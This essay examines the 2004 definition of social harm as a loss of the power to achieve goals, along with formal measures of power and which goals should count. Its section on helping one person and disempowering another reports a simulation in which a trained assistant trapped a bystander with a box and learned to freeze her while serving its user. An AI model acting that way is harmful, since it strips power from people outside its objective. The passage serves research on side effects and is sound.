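# Defining social harm as a loss of the power to achieve one's goals

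## The definition and where it comes from

A shopkeeper has always bought her stock on credit. Last month her suppliers heard a false rumour about her debts, and none of them would lend to her now. She doesn't know about the rumour, and her storeroom is full, so she has had no reason to ask for credit. Her income and mood haven't changed, but she can no longer buy stock on credit if she needs to.

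*Responsibility for Societies of Agents* (Conte and Paolucci, 2004) defines a social harm as a state of the world that implies a loss for some agent or set of agents, in that it "reduces their power to achieve their goals", whatever the victims themselves believe. Under this definition, the shopkeeper has already suffered a social harm. The victim may be an institution as well as a person. Conte and Paolucci proposed the definition as part of a theory of responsibility, in which agents are responsible for the social harms they have the power to prevent.

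### A definition for societies of people and programs

The idea comes from research on artificial societies, and only distantly from moral philosophy. Rosaria Conte worked at Italy's National Research Council in Rome on social simulation, the study of societies through computer models. One of her concerns was software agents, programs that act for their users with some independence, for instance by negotiating a price or dividing up a task. In *Artificial social intelligence*, Conte (1999) argued that many of the difficulties with such programs called for better social capacities, meaning the properties that let an agent adapt to a world with other agents. Conte and Paolucci (2003) presented their model of responsibility in *Social Responsibility for E-Governance* at a workshop on regulated agent-based systems, and the journal article followed in October 2004.

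Conte and Paolucci use "e-governance" to mean the indirect regulation of people and firms that use information technology, without necessarily issuing norms. In an online market where programs trade for their owners, for example, the operator could list forbidden acts, but would have to lengthen the list whenever a program did damage in a new way. Alternatively, after each case of damage, the operator could identify which participants could have prevented it, ask them to explain themselves, and let their reputations suffer if they had no good answer. Participants who expect this have a reason to look out for harm beforehand, including kinds of harm that nobody had thought to forbid. Conte and Paolucci hoped their analysis would help designers write protocols for attributing responsibility in this way, and they pointed to the reputation systems already used in electronic commerce.

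This plan requires a definition of harm. Where responsibility comes from breaking a rule, the rule settles what people have to answer for. Conte and Paolucci hold that responsibility does not imply the violation of any norm, so they use social harm to identify the states of the world for which agents answer. The plan also explains why the definition ignores what victims feel. A court or a firm has no feelings to hurt, and a trading program may have none either, so a test for every member of a mixed society cannot depend on the victim's feelings. It also cannot depend on what only the victim knows. Conte and Paolucci call responsibility "objective" in the sense that an external observer can assess it, and if responsibility depends on harm, the observer must be able to assess the harm too.

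### Agents, goals and powers

An agent here is anything that has goals and can act to achieve them, whether a person, an organisation or an artificial system. Any agent can be the victim of a social harm. Conte and Paolucci hold that an agent can be responsible for one only if it can predict events and deliberate about them, so a small child can suffer a social harm but cannot be responsible for one.

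A goal is a state of the world that an agent wants to bring about or keep. Finishing a degree is a goal, and so is staying healthy, even though staying healthy usually takes no special effort.

An agent has the power to achieve a goal when it has the abilities, resources and opportunities needed to achieve it. Some of these are internal to the agent, like strength or skill at planning. Others are external, like the money it controls, the office it holds or the opinion others have of it. Conte and Paolucci make this division when they discuss the power to prevent harm, but it applies equally to the power a victim loses, and it explains the case of the shopkeeper. Part of her power to restock was her suppliers' trust, which she could lose without any change in herself, and so without necessarily noticing.

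An institutional agent is an organisation that people treat as having goals and powers of its own. If a university loses its licence to award degrees, it loses the power to do what it exists for, even if every one of its professors finds a better post within the week. Conte and Paolucci, who took the notion from the logicians Carmo and Pacheco, wanted it because agents can have responsibilities for institutions and public goods as well as for individuals.

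### The clauses one by one

The definition makes harm a *state of the world*. No one need have caused the state, so a drought that empties a village's wells qualifies if it reduces what the villagers can achieve. Conte and Paolucci allow the state to be potential or actual, so an agent can be responsible for a harm while there is still time to avert it. The philosopher Rabenberg's discussion of other theories in *Harm* (2015) points to a difficulty with treating harm as a state. He observes that in ordinary English, to be harmed is to *get* harmed, which is an event, and that one cannot tell whether someone is harmed from the badness of her present state alone, without knowing something about how it came about. He is criticizing theories that make no comparison between states, so his point applies only weakly to the 2004 definition, where the verb "reduces" already implies a comparison. Conte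 and Paolucci do not specify which situation the victim's present power should be compared with.

The state must imply a *loss*. Conte and Paolucci give examples of what a victim can lose, such as life, physical integrity, resources, reputation, liberty and dignity. Rabenberg adopts one of the philosopher Ben Bradley's demands, that a theory of harm should identify what harms have in common and not merely list them correctly. Here the common core is power, since someone who has lost a leg, her savings or her good name can achieve less than before. Dignity fits less easily, because a humiliated person may still be able to do everything she could do the day before, and Conte and Paolucci include it without argument. They also write at one point of a loss of "power, means and resources" and at another of power alone. The two can differ. A thief who takes one of my three spare keys has taken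 a resource but has not reduced my power to enter the house.

The definition concerns a loss of the *power to achieve goals*, which is different from the failure of any one goal. Rain on a Saturday thwarts a picnic by making that particular goal fail. Losing one's sight disables, because it reduces the power to achieve many goals, whether or not the person was pursuing any of them at the time. The wording of the definition covers disabling even where no present goal fails, as with the shopkeeper and her full storeroom.

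The victim is an agent *or a set of agents*. For a set, "their power" could mean what each member can do alone or what the members can do together. An orchestra that has lost its only hall can no longer give a concert, though no single player could ever have given one alone. This loss is plain on the second reading but hard to find on the first. Conte and Paolucci's interest in public goods suggests that they would want to count it.

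Conte and Paolucci give two cases to support the last element, *independence of the victim's beliefs*. A person can lose her reputation through gossip whether or not she learns of it, so a victim's perception is not necessary for harm. Perception is not sufficient either. A successful person may cause others to suffer from envy, but Conte and Paolucci hold that this suffering is not a harm for which the successful person is socially responsible. The definition explicitly states only that perception is not necessary. That it is not sufficient follows from the requirement of a loss, assuming that envy hurts people without taking anything away from them.

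The word *social* is the least settled part of the definition. Conte and Paolucci write that the envy does not count because it is not "socially relevant", and that loss of power is only one dimension of social relevance. In a note they describe another, based on a group's interest in keeping its members fit for their roles and in having a few agents, rather than everybody, bear the burden of restoring them. A harm is socially relevant when the group has such an interest in avoiding it. The definition leaves out this condition, and adding it would change some judgments about what counts as a social harm. If the roof falls in on a recluse nobody depends on, he loses power and so suffers a social harm as defined, though his group may have no such interest in avoiding it. Conte and Paolucci also grant that societies differ over which harms they regard as social and which they think worse. So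 "objective" is probably best taken to mean only that an observer who knows the society's standards can assess the harm without consulting the victim.

Points like these stay open partly because the paper is, by its own description, "pre-formal". It has numbered conditions and letters for agents and states, but no logic for proving anything from them. In a single sentence, Conte and Paolucci suggest two ways to assess harm. The first is to look for a decrease in the futures in which the victim reaches its goals. The second is to rate the possible futures with a utility function, which assigns each future a number for how good it is for the agent. These methods can give different answers. A traveller who loses nine bad roads to the city and keeps the one good road has lost most of the futures in which she gets there on the first method, and perhaps nothing on the second. Conte and Paolucci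 call quantifying responsibility urgent, but leave it and the formal work to later studies.

### Harming and wronging

To wrong people is to treat them in a way they have a right or legitimate claim not to suffer, whereas harm depends on what happens to them. Rabenberg separates the two with a case from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, in which a billionaire loses a thousand dollars. If a thief takes the money, the thief wrongs her; if it goes astray by accident, no one does. The loss is the same either way, so Rabenberg concludes that the theft cannot decide whether she is harmed. He thinks she is harmed both times, though not severely, while Shiffrin thinks the accidental loss does not harm her at all. Under the 2004 definition, the thief's guilt is also irrelevant, and the answer depends on whether a thousand dollars makes any difference to what a billionaire can achieve, which one may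 well doubt.

An act can also wrong someone without harming them. If a clerk reads a stranger's medical file out of curiosity, tells no one and soon forgets it, the clerk has wronged the stranger but taken away none of her powers. A court that rightly imprisons a robber harms him without wronging anyone, because it takes away his liberty, which is on Conte and Paolucci's list of losses.

Bradley also demands that a theory of harm not presuppose that harming is morally wrong. The 2004 definition meets this demand because its conditions mention no fault, right or norm. As a result, much of what it counts as harm is justified. Shiffrin is troubled by theories that count every redistribution of undeserved goods as harm to the people who lose by it. Rabenberg replies that all political systems involve harms, and that these may be justifiable. Their dispute concerns theories of harm as lowered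 well-being, but it also applies to this definition, because a tax reduces what the taxpayer can achieve with her money. Anyone who adopts the definition has to side with Rabenberg and treat a finding of harm as the start of an inquiry into blame.

### Two rival conceptions

The most familiar alternative in philosophy ties harm to well-being, or how good a person's life is for her. In the counterfactual version, a person is harmed when she is worse off than she would otherwise have been. In the historical version, she is harmed when she is worse off than she was before. Both versions compare two situations, as Conte and Paolucci do, but they compare how well her life goes rather than what she is able to do.

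Suppose the shopkeeper sells her shop at Christmas and retires without ever having asked for credit. Her life may have gone exactly as it would have without the rumour. In that case, the rumour did not harm her if harm is lowered well-being, but it did harm her for some months if harm is lost power. Conversely, a ringing in the ears that leaves her as capable as ever seems to lower her well-being without reducing her power. A defender of the power account can reply that quiet is one of her goals and that she can no longer have it. A defender of the well-being account can reply that being able to do things is itself part of a good life. With enough such replies, the two accounts reach more similar verdicts, but the well-being account still requires a theory of what makes a life good, while the power account requires knowledge of the agent's goals. For a ministry or a trading program, the goals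 are much easier to identify, which is a fair reason to prefer the power account in the setting for which Conte and Paolucci wrote, though the reason has less weight in a hospital.

Shiffrin's own theory is closer to this definition. She holds that a harm is a condition so foreign to a person that it conflicts with their will or is cut off from it. She too starts from what the person wants, but she doesn't compare their situation with another one.

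The other rival account identifies harm with felt or perceived injury. This is attractive because pain is the clearest harm, and other people usually learn of a harm from the victim's complaint. But a complaint may be good evidence of harm without being the harm itself. The gossip case counts against this view, and so does a case that Rabenberg devised against Shiffrin, in which someone breaks an unconscious person's arm and then restores it to its original state. Rabenberg judges that the first act harmed her. If he is right, harm does not need to be felt. It is less clear whether the case also supports the power account, because an unconscious person cannot use her arm anyway. The answer depends on how one counts abilities that she is in no position to exercise.

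Envy is the weaker of Conte and Paolucci's two examples. The definition excludes only the feeling itself. If a man envied a colleague's success so much that he could no longer work, he would clearly have lost power, and the definition would count his condition as a harm.

Criminologists also use "social harm" to mean the damage that social arrangements do to people, whether or not the law forbids it.

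### What became of the definition

In *Social Responsibility Among Deliberative Agents*, Turrini, Paolucci and Conte (2006) carried out some of the formal work that the first paper had promised. They used a modified logic of what agents can bring about over time and what they know, and they again treated damage as a reduction of power. Few people outside the original group of researchers seem to have taken up the definition. RePEc, a bibliographic database for economics, lists no works that cite Conte and Paolucci's 2004 article, though the database is incomplete. Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos list twelve works on responsibility among artificial agents in *Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents*, and the 2004 article is not one of them, but they were setting the topic aside and did not claim to cover it.

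The other half of the theory, responsibility as the power to prevent, is common in this field, but without the restriction to harm. In *Coalitional Responsibility in Strategic Settings* (2013), Bulling and Dastani called a group responsible for an outcome of any kind if it is, roughly, the smallest group that can prevent it. For example, two parties with a joint majority in parliament are responsible for the enactment of a law, good or bad, because together they could block it. Bulling and Dastani describe their notion as "free of any moral connotation". Conte and Paolucci's notion could not be as free of it, since they wanted to know who should repair what.

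Later researchers have also worked on the measurement that the 2004 article left for later. *Quantified Degrees of Group Responsibility* (2018) gives two ways to grade a group's potential to preclude a state of affairs. Mu and Oren (2026), in *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, use a logic of probability and strategy to measure how much causal responsibility an agent bears for an outcome. Both papers measure responsibility rather than how much power a victim has lost, which one would need to know to say how bad a social harm is.

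## What power to achieve a goal is, and how its loss can be measured

To judge whether a state of the world has reduced someone's power, an observer has to know what the power consisted of and how much remains. Conte and Paolucci divide power into internal and external sources but do not measure it. Cristiano Castelfranchi, a cognitive scientist at the same research council in Rome, has analysed power in more detail with several co-authors since about 1990.

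### Abilities, resources and other people

In *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022), Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone describe an agent by its beliefs, goals, possible actions, plans for combining those actions, and resources. They too hold that power requires ability and internal or external resources. An agent has power only in a given context and at a given time, so it also depends on opportunity. A trained baker with flour and an electric oven can bake bread, but not during a power cut.

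Falcone and Castelfranchi also give each agent a "degree of ability" for each task, a number between 0 and 1 for the probability of success. An agent with the power to do something has a degree of ability above some high threshold, and an agent without it falls below a lower one. Between the two thresholds, it is uncertain whether the agent has the power. The number suits the 2004 definition better than the thresholds do. If a dry spring lowers a farmer's chance of a harvest from 0.95 to 0.85, he may well still have the power to bring in a harvest, but he has less of it. Falcone and Castelfranchi also hold that an agent does not really have a power it is unaware of, which makes knowledge part of ability.

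Few people can achieve much alone, so a large part of anyone's power runs through others. Miceli and Cesta (1993), in *Strategic Social Planning*, give a formula for this dependence, which they had worked out with Castelfranchi the year before. Agent x depends on agent y, with regard to an act a and a goal p, when

GOAL(x, p) and not CANDO(x, a) and CANDO(y, a) and (DONE-BY(y, a) implies EVENTUALLY(p)).

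In words, x has the goal p and cannot do action a, but y can, and p will come about if y does a. In their example, John wants the e-mail server at his research centre to work again. He doesn't know how to reset it, but his colleague Carol does.

The formula is weaker than Miceli and Cesta's explanation of it, which is that x cannot realize p at all. Suppose John could not reset the server but could switch on a spare one. He would still depend on Carol by the formula, which covers only resetting the server, but he would lose very little power if she went on holiday. Measuring how much power someone loses when a helper disappears therefore requires looking at every way of reaching the goal.

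The formula also leaves out whether y is willing to help. Miceli and Cesta treat this as a separate problem and describe three ways for John to solve it. He can find someone who is going to reset the server anyway, someone who will help out of kindness or duty, or someone who needs a favour from him. Carol needs a translation into ancient Greek, which John knows well, so his Greek is part of his power to get the server running. If Carol finds another translator, John loses that part of his power, even though his abilities and the server haven't changed. The shopkeeper in the opening example suffered a loss of this kind. After the rumour, her suppliers could still lend to her, so by the formula she depended on them just as before, but they were no longer willing to.

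How much the loss of a helper matters also depends on how the helpers combine. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish OR-dependence, where any one of several agents is enough, from AND-dependence, where the agent needs them all. Suppose someone has three possible helpers, each available nine times out of ten, independently of the others. If any one will do, the chance of success is 1 − 0.1³, or 0.999. If all three are needed, it is 0.9³, or about 0.73. If one helper then emigrates, the chance falls to 0.99 in the OR case and to zero in the AND case.

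### Thwarting and disabling

In Conte and Paolucci's article, a bad state can reduce its victim's power or thwart one of the victim's goals. Their definition of social harm uses the first notion. Shortly afterwards, they define two kinds of power that one agent can have over another, and these definitions use only the second. Agent x has *negative power* over y if x can bring about a state p, where p implies that some goal q of y's does not hold. Agent x has *aversive power* if x can prevent such a state.

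Disabling can occur without thwarting, as it did for the shopkeeper. Or suppose someone lets the air out of a woman's spare tyre, and she drives home that evening on four sound tyres. She gets home, so the flat spare did not thwart her goal. But during the drive she had less power to get home than before the spare was flattened, because a puncture would have stranded her.

Thwarting can occur without disabling when the victim had no power over the outcome. A football supporter who wants her team to win is thwarted if a striker for the other side scores in the last minute and her team fails to win, but she loses no power because she never had any over the result. By contrast, a stranger who buys the last seat on the evening train thwarts another traveller's goal of catching it and also takes away her power to catch it. In general, once a state rules out a goal, nobody has the power to achieve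 it any more, so thwarting brings at least a small loss of power to any victim who had some to begin with. People who say that a beaten chess player has lost none of her power mean her power to win other games.

The mismatch matters because Conte and Paolucci tie responsibility to aversive power. If their definitions are read literally, the goalkeeper who might have saved the shot has aversive power over a state that does the supporter no social harm. A neighbour who sees the tyre being let down and could stop it has no aversive power over that state, although he could prevent a social harm. Replacing "p implies not q" with "p reduces y's power to achieve q" would easily fix this. Conte and Paolucci would probably accept the change, since their basic definition of social responsibility requires only that an agent can prevent or reduce a social harm.

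They warn that the two definitions need a richer logic than they supply. If p can only be true or false, preventing p is the same as bringing about its opposite, and distinguishing the two requires a logic of time. The word "implies" is also too limited, because a state that cuts the chance of q from 0.9 to 0.1 does not imply that q fails. A measure of lost power therefore has to allow for degrees.

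### Three measures

None of the three measures below comes from the 2004 article. Each assigns a number to an agent's situation s. The loss is the number for a baseline minus the number for the actual situation, and choosing the baseline is a separate problem.

The measure closest to the wording of the definition is a weighted sum over goals:

P(s) = Σ w(g) × C(s, g).

Here C(s, g) is the best chance of achieving goal g that any course of action would give the agent, and w(g) is that goal's weight. The two are multiplied for each goal on the list, and the products are added up. C is close to Falcone and Castelfranchi's degree of ability, assuming the agent chooses the best available plan.

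Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose that AI systems protect a quantity related to this sum. For each goal a person might have, they estimate the probability that she would attain it if she pursued it, with a discount for delay. They raise each of these numbers to a power greater than 1, add them up, and take the logarithm to base 2. They give every possible goal the same weight. They also use a model of how people actually behave, whereas the sum above assumes the best behaviour. Suppose a visitor stands at a door with a keypad and doesn't know the code. Some sequence of keys opens the door, so her best chance is 1, though in practice she will fail. A model of her behaviour sensibly gives her a low chance. But it also implies that a person who gives up easily has little power, even if nothing else prevents her from attaining her goals.

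The second measure is attainable utility, the value that an agent could secure if it pursued a given aim optimally:

U(s, R) = max over π of E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …].

R is a reward function, which scores each state by how well it serves the aim. A policy π is a rule for what to do in every state, and s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the agent passes through, starting from s. E is the expected value, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the aim is only to reach some state once, and delay doesn't matter, attainable utility equals the best chance C.

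Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli used this measure in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) to keep artificial agents from causing damage as a side effect. The designer gives the agent a main task and a set of other reward functions. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) writes the penalty as

(λ/n) × Σ |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|,

where Q(s, a) is the value attainable for one of the n other reward functions after the act a, Q(s, ∅) is the value attainable after doing nothing, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. Two changes would turn this into a measure of harm. These values belong to the agent that acts, and one would need those of the agent it might harm. The penalty also treats gains and losses alike, while a measure of harm should count only the losses. One finding carries over, at least as a hope. Turner and his colleagues found that the penalty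 tended to preserve the agent's ability to pursue the correct aim even when the designer had left that aim off the list. If the same is true of victims, an observer might detect lost power from a sample of goals, without knowing the ones the victim really has.

The third measure, empowerment, does without goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in 2005 as the maximum information that an agent's actions can carry about later states:

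E(s) = max over p of I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

H(S′) is the uncertainty about the later state S′, measured in bits; a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the agent's action A is known. The difference between them, called mutual information, is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome. If the outcome is the same whatever the agent does, empowerment is zero. The letter p stands for the probabilities with which the agent picks its actions, and the formula uses the ones that give the highest result. Empowerment therefore depends on what an agent could do, and *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, stresses that the agent need not do any of it.

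In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012), Jung, Polani and Stone explain why the maximum mutual information between actions and resulting states matters. They imagine an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picks each action equally often, it will almost always end up in the first state, and the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits. If it takes the last action half the time, the mutual information rises to one bit. This maximum better describes the agent's power, since the agent can freely choose between the two outcomes.

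### The courier and the bridge

A courier can reach eight villages from her depot, one on each trip. After a bridge closes, she can reach only two, and her only customer lives in one of them. To illustrate attainable utility, suppose also that a village beyond the river would pay 50 for a delivery and each of the others would pay 10.

| | Bridge open | Bridge closed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching her customer | 1 | 1 |
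| Sum over goals, every village with weight 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Sum over goals, all the weight on her customer's village | 1 | 1 |
| Attainable utility, if the aim is the best-paid single trip | 50 | 10 |
| Empowerment | 3 bits | 1 bit |

The closure has disabled her, because she can now reach only a quarter of the places she could reach before, though it has not thwarted her present goal. The empowerment figures follow from a general rule in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026). Under perfect control, an agent that can choose freely among N distinguishable states has log₂ N bits of empowerment. Eight places therefore gave her 3 bits and two places give her 1, with each lost bit halving her options. Heitzig and Potham's measure gives the same figures, because it also equals log₂ k for a person who can attain any one of k goals with certainty.

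Under this definition, the closed bridge is a social harm to the courier if the goals that count include reaching the other six villages, but not if the only goal that counts is serving her present customer.

The figures also depend on what counts as an outcome. If staying at the depot is a ninth possibility, the courier goes from log₂ 9 to log₂ 3, a loss of about 1.6 bits instead of 2. If the depot is left out, but one of the two remaining villages is counted as a hundred separate houses and every other village as one place, she goes from 107 outcomes to 101 and seems to lose less than a tenth of a bit. Somebody has to decide which differences between outcomes to count before anyone can measure her loss.

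### Helping one person and disempowering another

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, used a measure of this family to study unintended loss of power. They simulated small grids of squares with walls and movable boxes, each shared by three agents: a user, a bystander and an artificial assistant. The user and the bystander follow planned paths towards goal squares, and a box in the way stops them. The assistant learns by trial and error to increase the user's empowerment. Its objective does not include the bystander, and it has no information about what either the user or the bystander is trying to reach.

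The measure is mutual information without the maximum, which Yang and colleagues call effective empowerment. The bystander's loss is her total over an episode with a reference assistant, for example one that moves at random, minus her total with the trained assistant. Their estimation procedure simulates each possible first step by the bystander, then moves everyone at random for a while and records where she ends up. So in practice the number measures how much information her next step gives about her later position. It will register a box that the assistant has left in her way, but it is less suited to a loss that comes from how the assistant would respond to her, because the assistant also moves at random in these simulations.

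The trained assistant disempowered the bystander in 27 to 96 per cent of the randomly generated grids, depending on the condition. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even on identical grids, and a more capable assistant did not always do more damage. In one grid, the assistant freed the user by pushing a box into a hallway and leaving it there, which shut the bystander in. Stepping aside would have helped the user just as much. In another condition, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four time steps, and it learned to do so although its training rewarded only the user's empowerment.

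Yang and colleagues also made 110 variants of one grid by moving the goal and a key that the agents needed. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't use the box to block it. They then retrained the assistant on those 106 variants to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of the variants and did not change significantly in the rest. She also reached her goals more often than with the original assistant, and the user reached his less often.

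The percentages describe these grids and are weak evidence of how often such losses occur elsewhere. The program that generated the random grids placed the user where boxes could trap him, so that the assistant would have something to do. The bystander also never adapted to what the assistant did, as a real person might. The experiment does show that an agent can disable someone merely by helping someone else, even if it has no goal that opposes hers and doesn't know what she wants. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that the bystander loses on balance if the assistant often enough chooses acts that help the user at her expense, and her gains from its other behaviour are too small to make up for them. This result is little more than a sum of her gains and losses. The more useful observation is that such acts are easy to find wherever two people need the same narrow passage and a third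 party can close it.

### What each measure misses

Empowerment counts control over things nobody cares about. Suppose the courier's van has a screen that can show any of 256 pictures. With the bridge closed, she can choose between two villages and among 256 pictures, which makes 512 outcomes, or 9 bits. By this measure she has far more power than when she had the bridge and no screen. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that the problem has no upper limit. An assistant that maximizes empowerment can choose to give a person broad influence over irrelevant details even when it could let her attain every goal she might hold.

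A person can have full control over where she ends up and still fail to reach her goals. If a prankster swaps the signposts so that each road leads to a village other than the one on its sign, the courier's choice still determines where she goes, so her empowerment is still 3 bits, but she never arrives where she meant to. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the same situation as an interface that someone has rewired so that every goal yields the wrong outcome. The weighted sum also misses this loss if it assumes the best course of action, because she could reach the right village by following the wrong sign. Heitzig and Potham's version detects the loss because a realistic model of the courier assumes that she trusts the signs.

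Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that when goals exclude one another, a person's success across them sets a minimum for her empowerment. A courier who can reliably reach whichever of eight villages she wants must have at least 3 bits of empowerment. If her empowerment has fallen to 1 bit, she can no longer reliably reach all eight. A steep fall is therefore good evidence that someone has lost power over a range of separate goals, but a steady value is not evidence that she has kept it. In randomly generated simulated environments, the measures that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared were correlated but identified the same state as best only about half the time.

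A different fault of the weighted sum is that it counts successes that do not depend on the agent. If the courier wants the sun to rise tomorrow, her best chance of success is practically 1, which raises the sum. Yang and colleagues make a related objection to measures of which states remain reachable. A bystander might still get to every room, but only because others take her there, in which case her own choices would make no difference. Subtracting from each chance the chance of success if the agent did nothing would exclude such successes, but a healthy person who stays healthy without trying would then seem to have no power to stay healthy, and an illness could not reduce that power.

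The sum also treats goals one at a time. Suppose two people want the same ten items, which cost 1,000 euros each. One person has 1,000 euros and the other has 10,000. Each can certainly buy any one of the items, so both score 10, and the richer person's score stays the same even if a thief takes 9,000 euros from her. Counting each combination of items as a separate goal fixes this. There are 1,023 ways to pick one or more of the ten items, and the richer person can afford all of them, while the poorer one can afford only the ten single items. But the list of goals then grows very quickly, and most of its entries are combinations that nobody has ever thought of wanting.

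Attainable utility can account for combinations, because a reward function can give a higher number to having two things than to having one. Its weakness is that it depends only on the agent's best plan, so losing every alternative doesn't count as a loss unless the calculation includes some chance that the plan will fail. A flat spare tyre, for example, counts as a loss only if punctures are possible in the model.

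### Weighing goals and comparing persons

Someone also has to choose the weights. Equal weights can still favor some goals, depending on how one writes the list. If one splits "reach the customer's village" into a morning goal and an afternoon goal, that village counts twice. Heitzig and Potham deliberately weight goals equally. They argue that a person's actual goals change and that an AI system can't reliably identify them, so they count every condition she might desire. One could instead use the victim's own priorities, or someone else's view of what matters to her, but then the measure is only as good as that judgment. Someone must also decide which goals belong on the list.

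A sum of someone's chances of reaching each goal also needs to account for reliability. For example, one courier can reach one village with certainty, while another has a van that takes her to one of eight villages at random. Each courier's chances add up to 1. Heitzig and Potham distinguish the two by applying an exponent to each chance before adding. They suggest an exponent of 2, which leaves the first courier at 1 and reduces the second to 8 × (1/8)², or 1/8. In bits, the first has 0 and the second has −3. That ranking seems right, because the second courier has no say in where she goes.

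Comparing losses between people is harder. Attainable utility can't be used for this, because the scale of a reward function is arbitrary. Multiplying all of a person's rewards by a hundred leaves her behavior unchanged but makes her loss a hundred times as large. Chances of success run from 0 to 1 for everybody, and Heitzig and Potham point out that this keeps any one person from dominating the total with unbounded utilities. But the lists of goals still aren't comparable, because someone with a longer or more finely divided list will tend to show larger losses from the same event. Comparing institutions with people is harder still, because these measures provide no way to decide how many of a ministry's goals should count for as much as one of a patient's.

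Even when two people have the same list, we have to decide how a loss to one compares with a gain to the other. Suppose two couriers can each reach eight villages, and a new road scheme leaves one of them with two. If we add up villages, the other courier would have to reach 14 for the scheme to cause no loss overall. If we add up bits, as Yang and colleagues did when they trained an assistant to serve two people, the other courier would have to reach 32, because the couriers had 3 bits each before the scheme and would have 1 and 5 after it, which is 6 in total both times.

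Heitzig and Potham combine people's power with a formula that gives most weight to those who have least. They had already asked for such a rule in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), to keep an AI system from concentrating power in a few hands. In the later paper, total power is −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where I is each person's power in bits and ξ sets how strongly the formula favours the weakest. With ξ at 1, the two couriers start with a total of 2 bits. Once one of them can reach only two villages, the total stays below 1 bit no matter how many villages the other can reach, so no gain by the second courier could make up for the first one's loss.

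## Which goals count: present aims, interests, needs and the conditions of action

The courier lost most of her power when the bridge closed if every village counts as a goal, but none if only her customer's village does. Conte and Paolucci refer to the victim's goals. On the most literal reading, these are the goals she has at the time. The advantage of this reading is that nobody else's opinion of her life affects the result. But people's goals depend partly on what they can get, so on this reading someone who has learned to want little can be harmed only a little.

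### The captive and the niece

Suppose raiders capture a man of twenty-five and sell him to a farmer. In his first year as a slave, he wants to go home, marry and work for himself, and he can't do any of it. Ten years later, he wants only enough food, a dry bed and quiet evenings, and the farmer lets him have them. Philosophers call wants like these adaptive preferences, because they have adjusted to the few options he has. The objection to counting only present goals runs as follows:

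1. An agent suffers a social harm only if some state of the world reduces its power to achieve the goals that count.
2. The only goals that count are those the agent has at the time.
3. Someone who has gone without an option for long enough may no longer have any goal that requires it.
4. Withholding the option from such a person is therefore not a social harm to them.
5. Yet slavery still harms the man in his tenth year, and gravely.

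Step 4 follows from the first three, and it contradicts step 5 if the man has adapted completely. Step 1 is the 2004 definition with the words "that count" added, and step 3 only has to be true of some people. Anyone who accepts step 5 must therefore give up either step 2 or the definition. Keeping step 2 would also have the perverse result that the harm shrinks each year as the man loses hope, so a farmer could reduce it either by freeing him or by destroying his hope.

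A defender of present goals can reply that the man has little power even over the things he still wants. His quiet evenings depend on the farmer's permission, much as John's e-mail depended on Carol, and the farmer could sell him tomorrow. This reply probably works for most real slaves, but not for one whose master is reliably kind. It also misidentifies the harm. A free tenant might be just as unsure of his quiet evenings, but we would not say he had lost as much as the slave.

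Manipulation raises a further problem for counting only present goals. A woman has a place to study medicine abroad. Her uncle wants an unpaid housekeeper, so for two years he praises her cooking and turns cold whenever she mentions the course, until she no longer wants to go. Then he writes to the university in her name and gives up the place. The first step changed her goals but left her abilities, money and place as they were, so she could still have become a doctor if she had tried. By the time the second step took away that power, she no longer had the goal. If only present goals count, neither step was a social harm, although together they deprived her of a medical career. The first step might count if the uncle had lied to her about her talents, because people who don't know what they can do have less power to do it, but he didn't need to lie to change her goals.

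One could instead judge the second step by the goals the niece had before her uncle changed them. This gives the right answer for both her and the captive. But people also drop goals for good reasons. An accountant who wanted to be an astronaut when he was ten suffers no harm at fifty if the space agency lowers its age limit. So this test requires a way to distinguish goals a person has outgrown from goals someone else has taken away. It also fails for anyone born into slavery and raised to want nothing else, because such a person has no earlier goals to judge by.

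### Interests

In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg adopted the usual view among jurists that a person suffers harm when someone "invades (blocks or thwarts) one of his interests". People have an interest in something if they stand to gain or lose depending on how it turns out.

Feinberg divides interests into two kinds. *Ulterior interests* rest on stable, long-range objectives that a person values at least partly for their own sake, such as raising a family or writing a book. The want must be deep-rooted, the person must have a reasonable hope of fulfilling it, and their own efforts must make some difference to whether it is fulfilled. A passing wish to see a film doesn't create an ulterior interest, and neither does a football supporter's longing for a win, unless he has bet on the match. *Welfare interests* are interests in "the indispensable means to one's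 ulterior goals, whatever the latter may be", such as health and enough money.

Ulterior interests alone would give little basis for saying that the captive is harmed. Feinberg says that these interests change when our wants change, so a captive who stopped wanting to go home would lose the interest in doing so. The captive might lose it even while still wanting to go home, because a slave who desperately wants to be free but has no reasonable hope of it does not meet Feinberg's conditions for having such an interest.

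So the verdict depends on whether liberty is one of the captive's welfare interests. Feinberg holds that people have some welfare interests in things they don't want, and he mentions an interest in liberty. But the words "whatever the latter may be" have two meanings. If a welfare interest is a means to almost any aims a person could have, then liberty qualifies. If it is a means to that person's own aims, whichever they are, then the captive doesn't need liberty, since he can eat, sleep and enjoy his evenings without it. The first meaning fits Feinberg's examples better. He adds that someone who depends entirely on another person's help has a welfare interest in that person's good fortune, provided the help is sure to continue while the helper prospers. On those terms, the captive would also have a stake in the farm's success.

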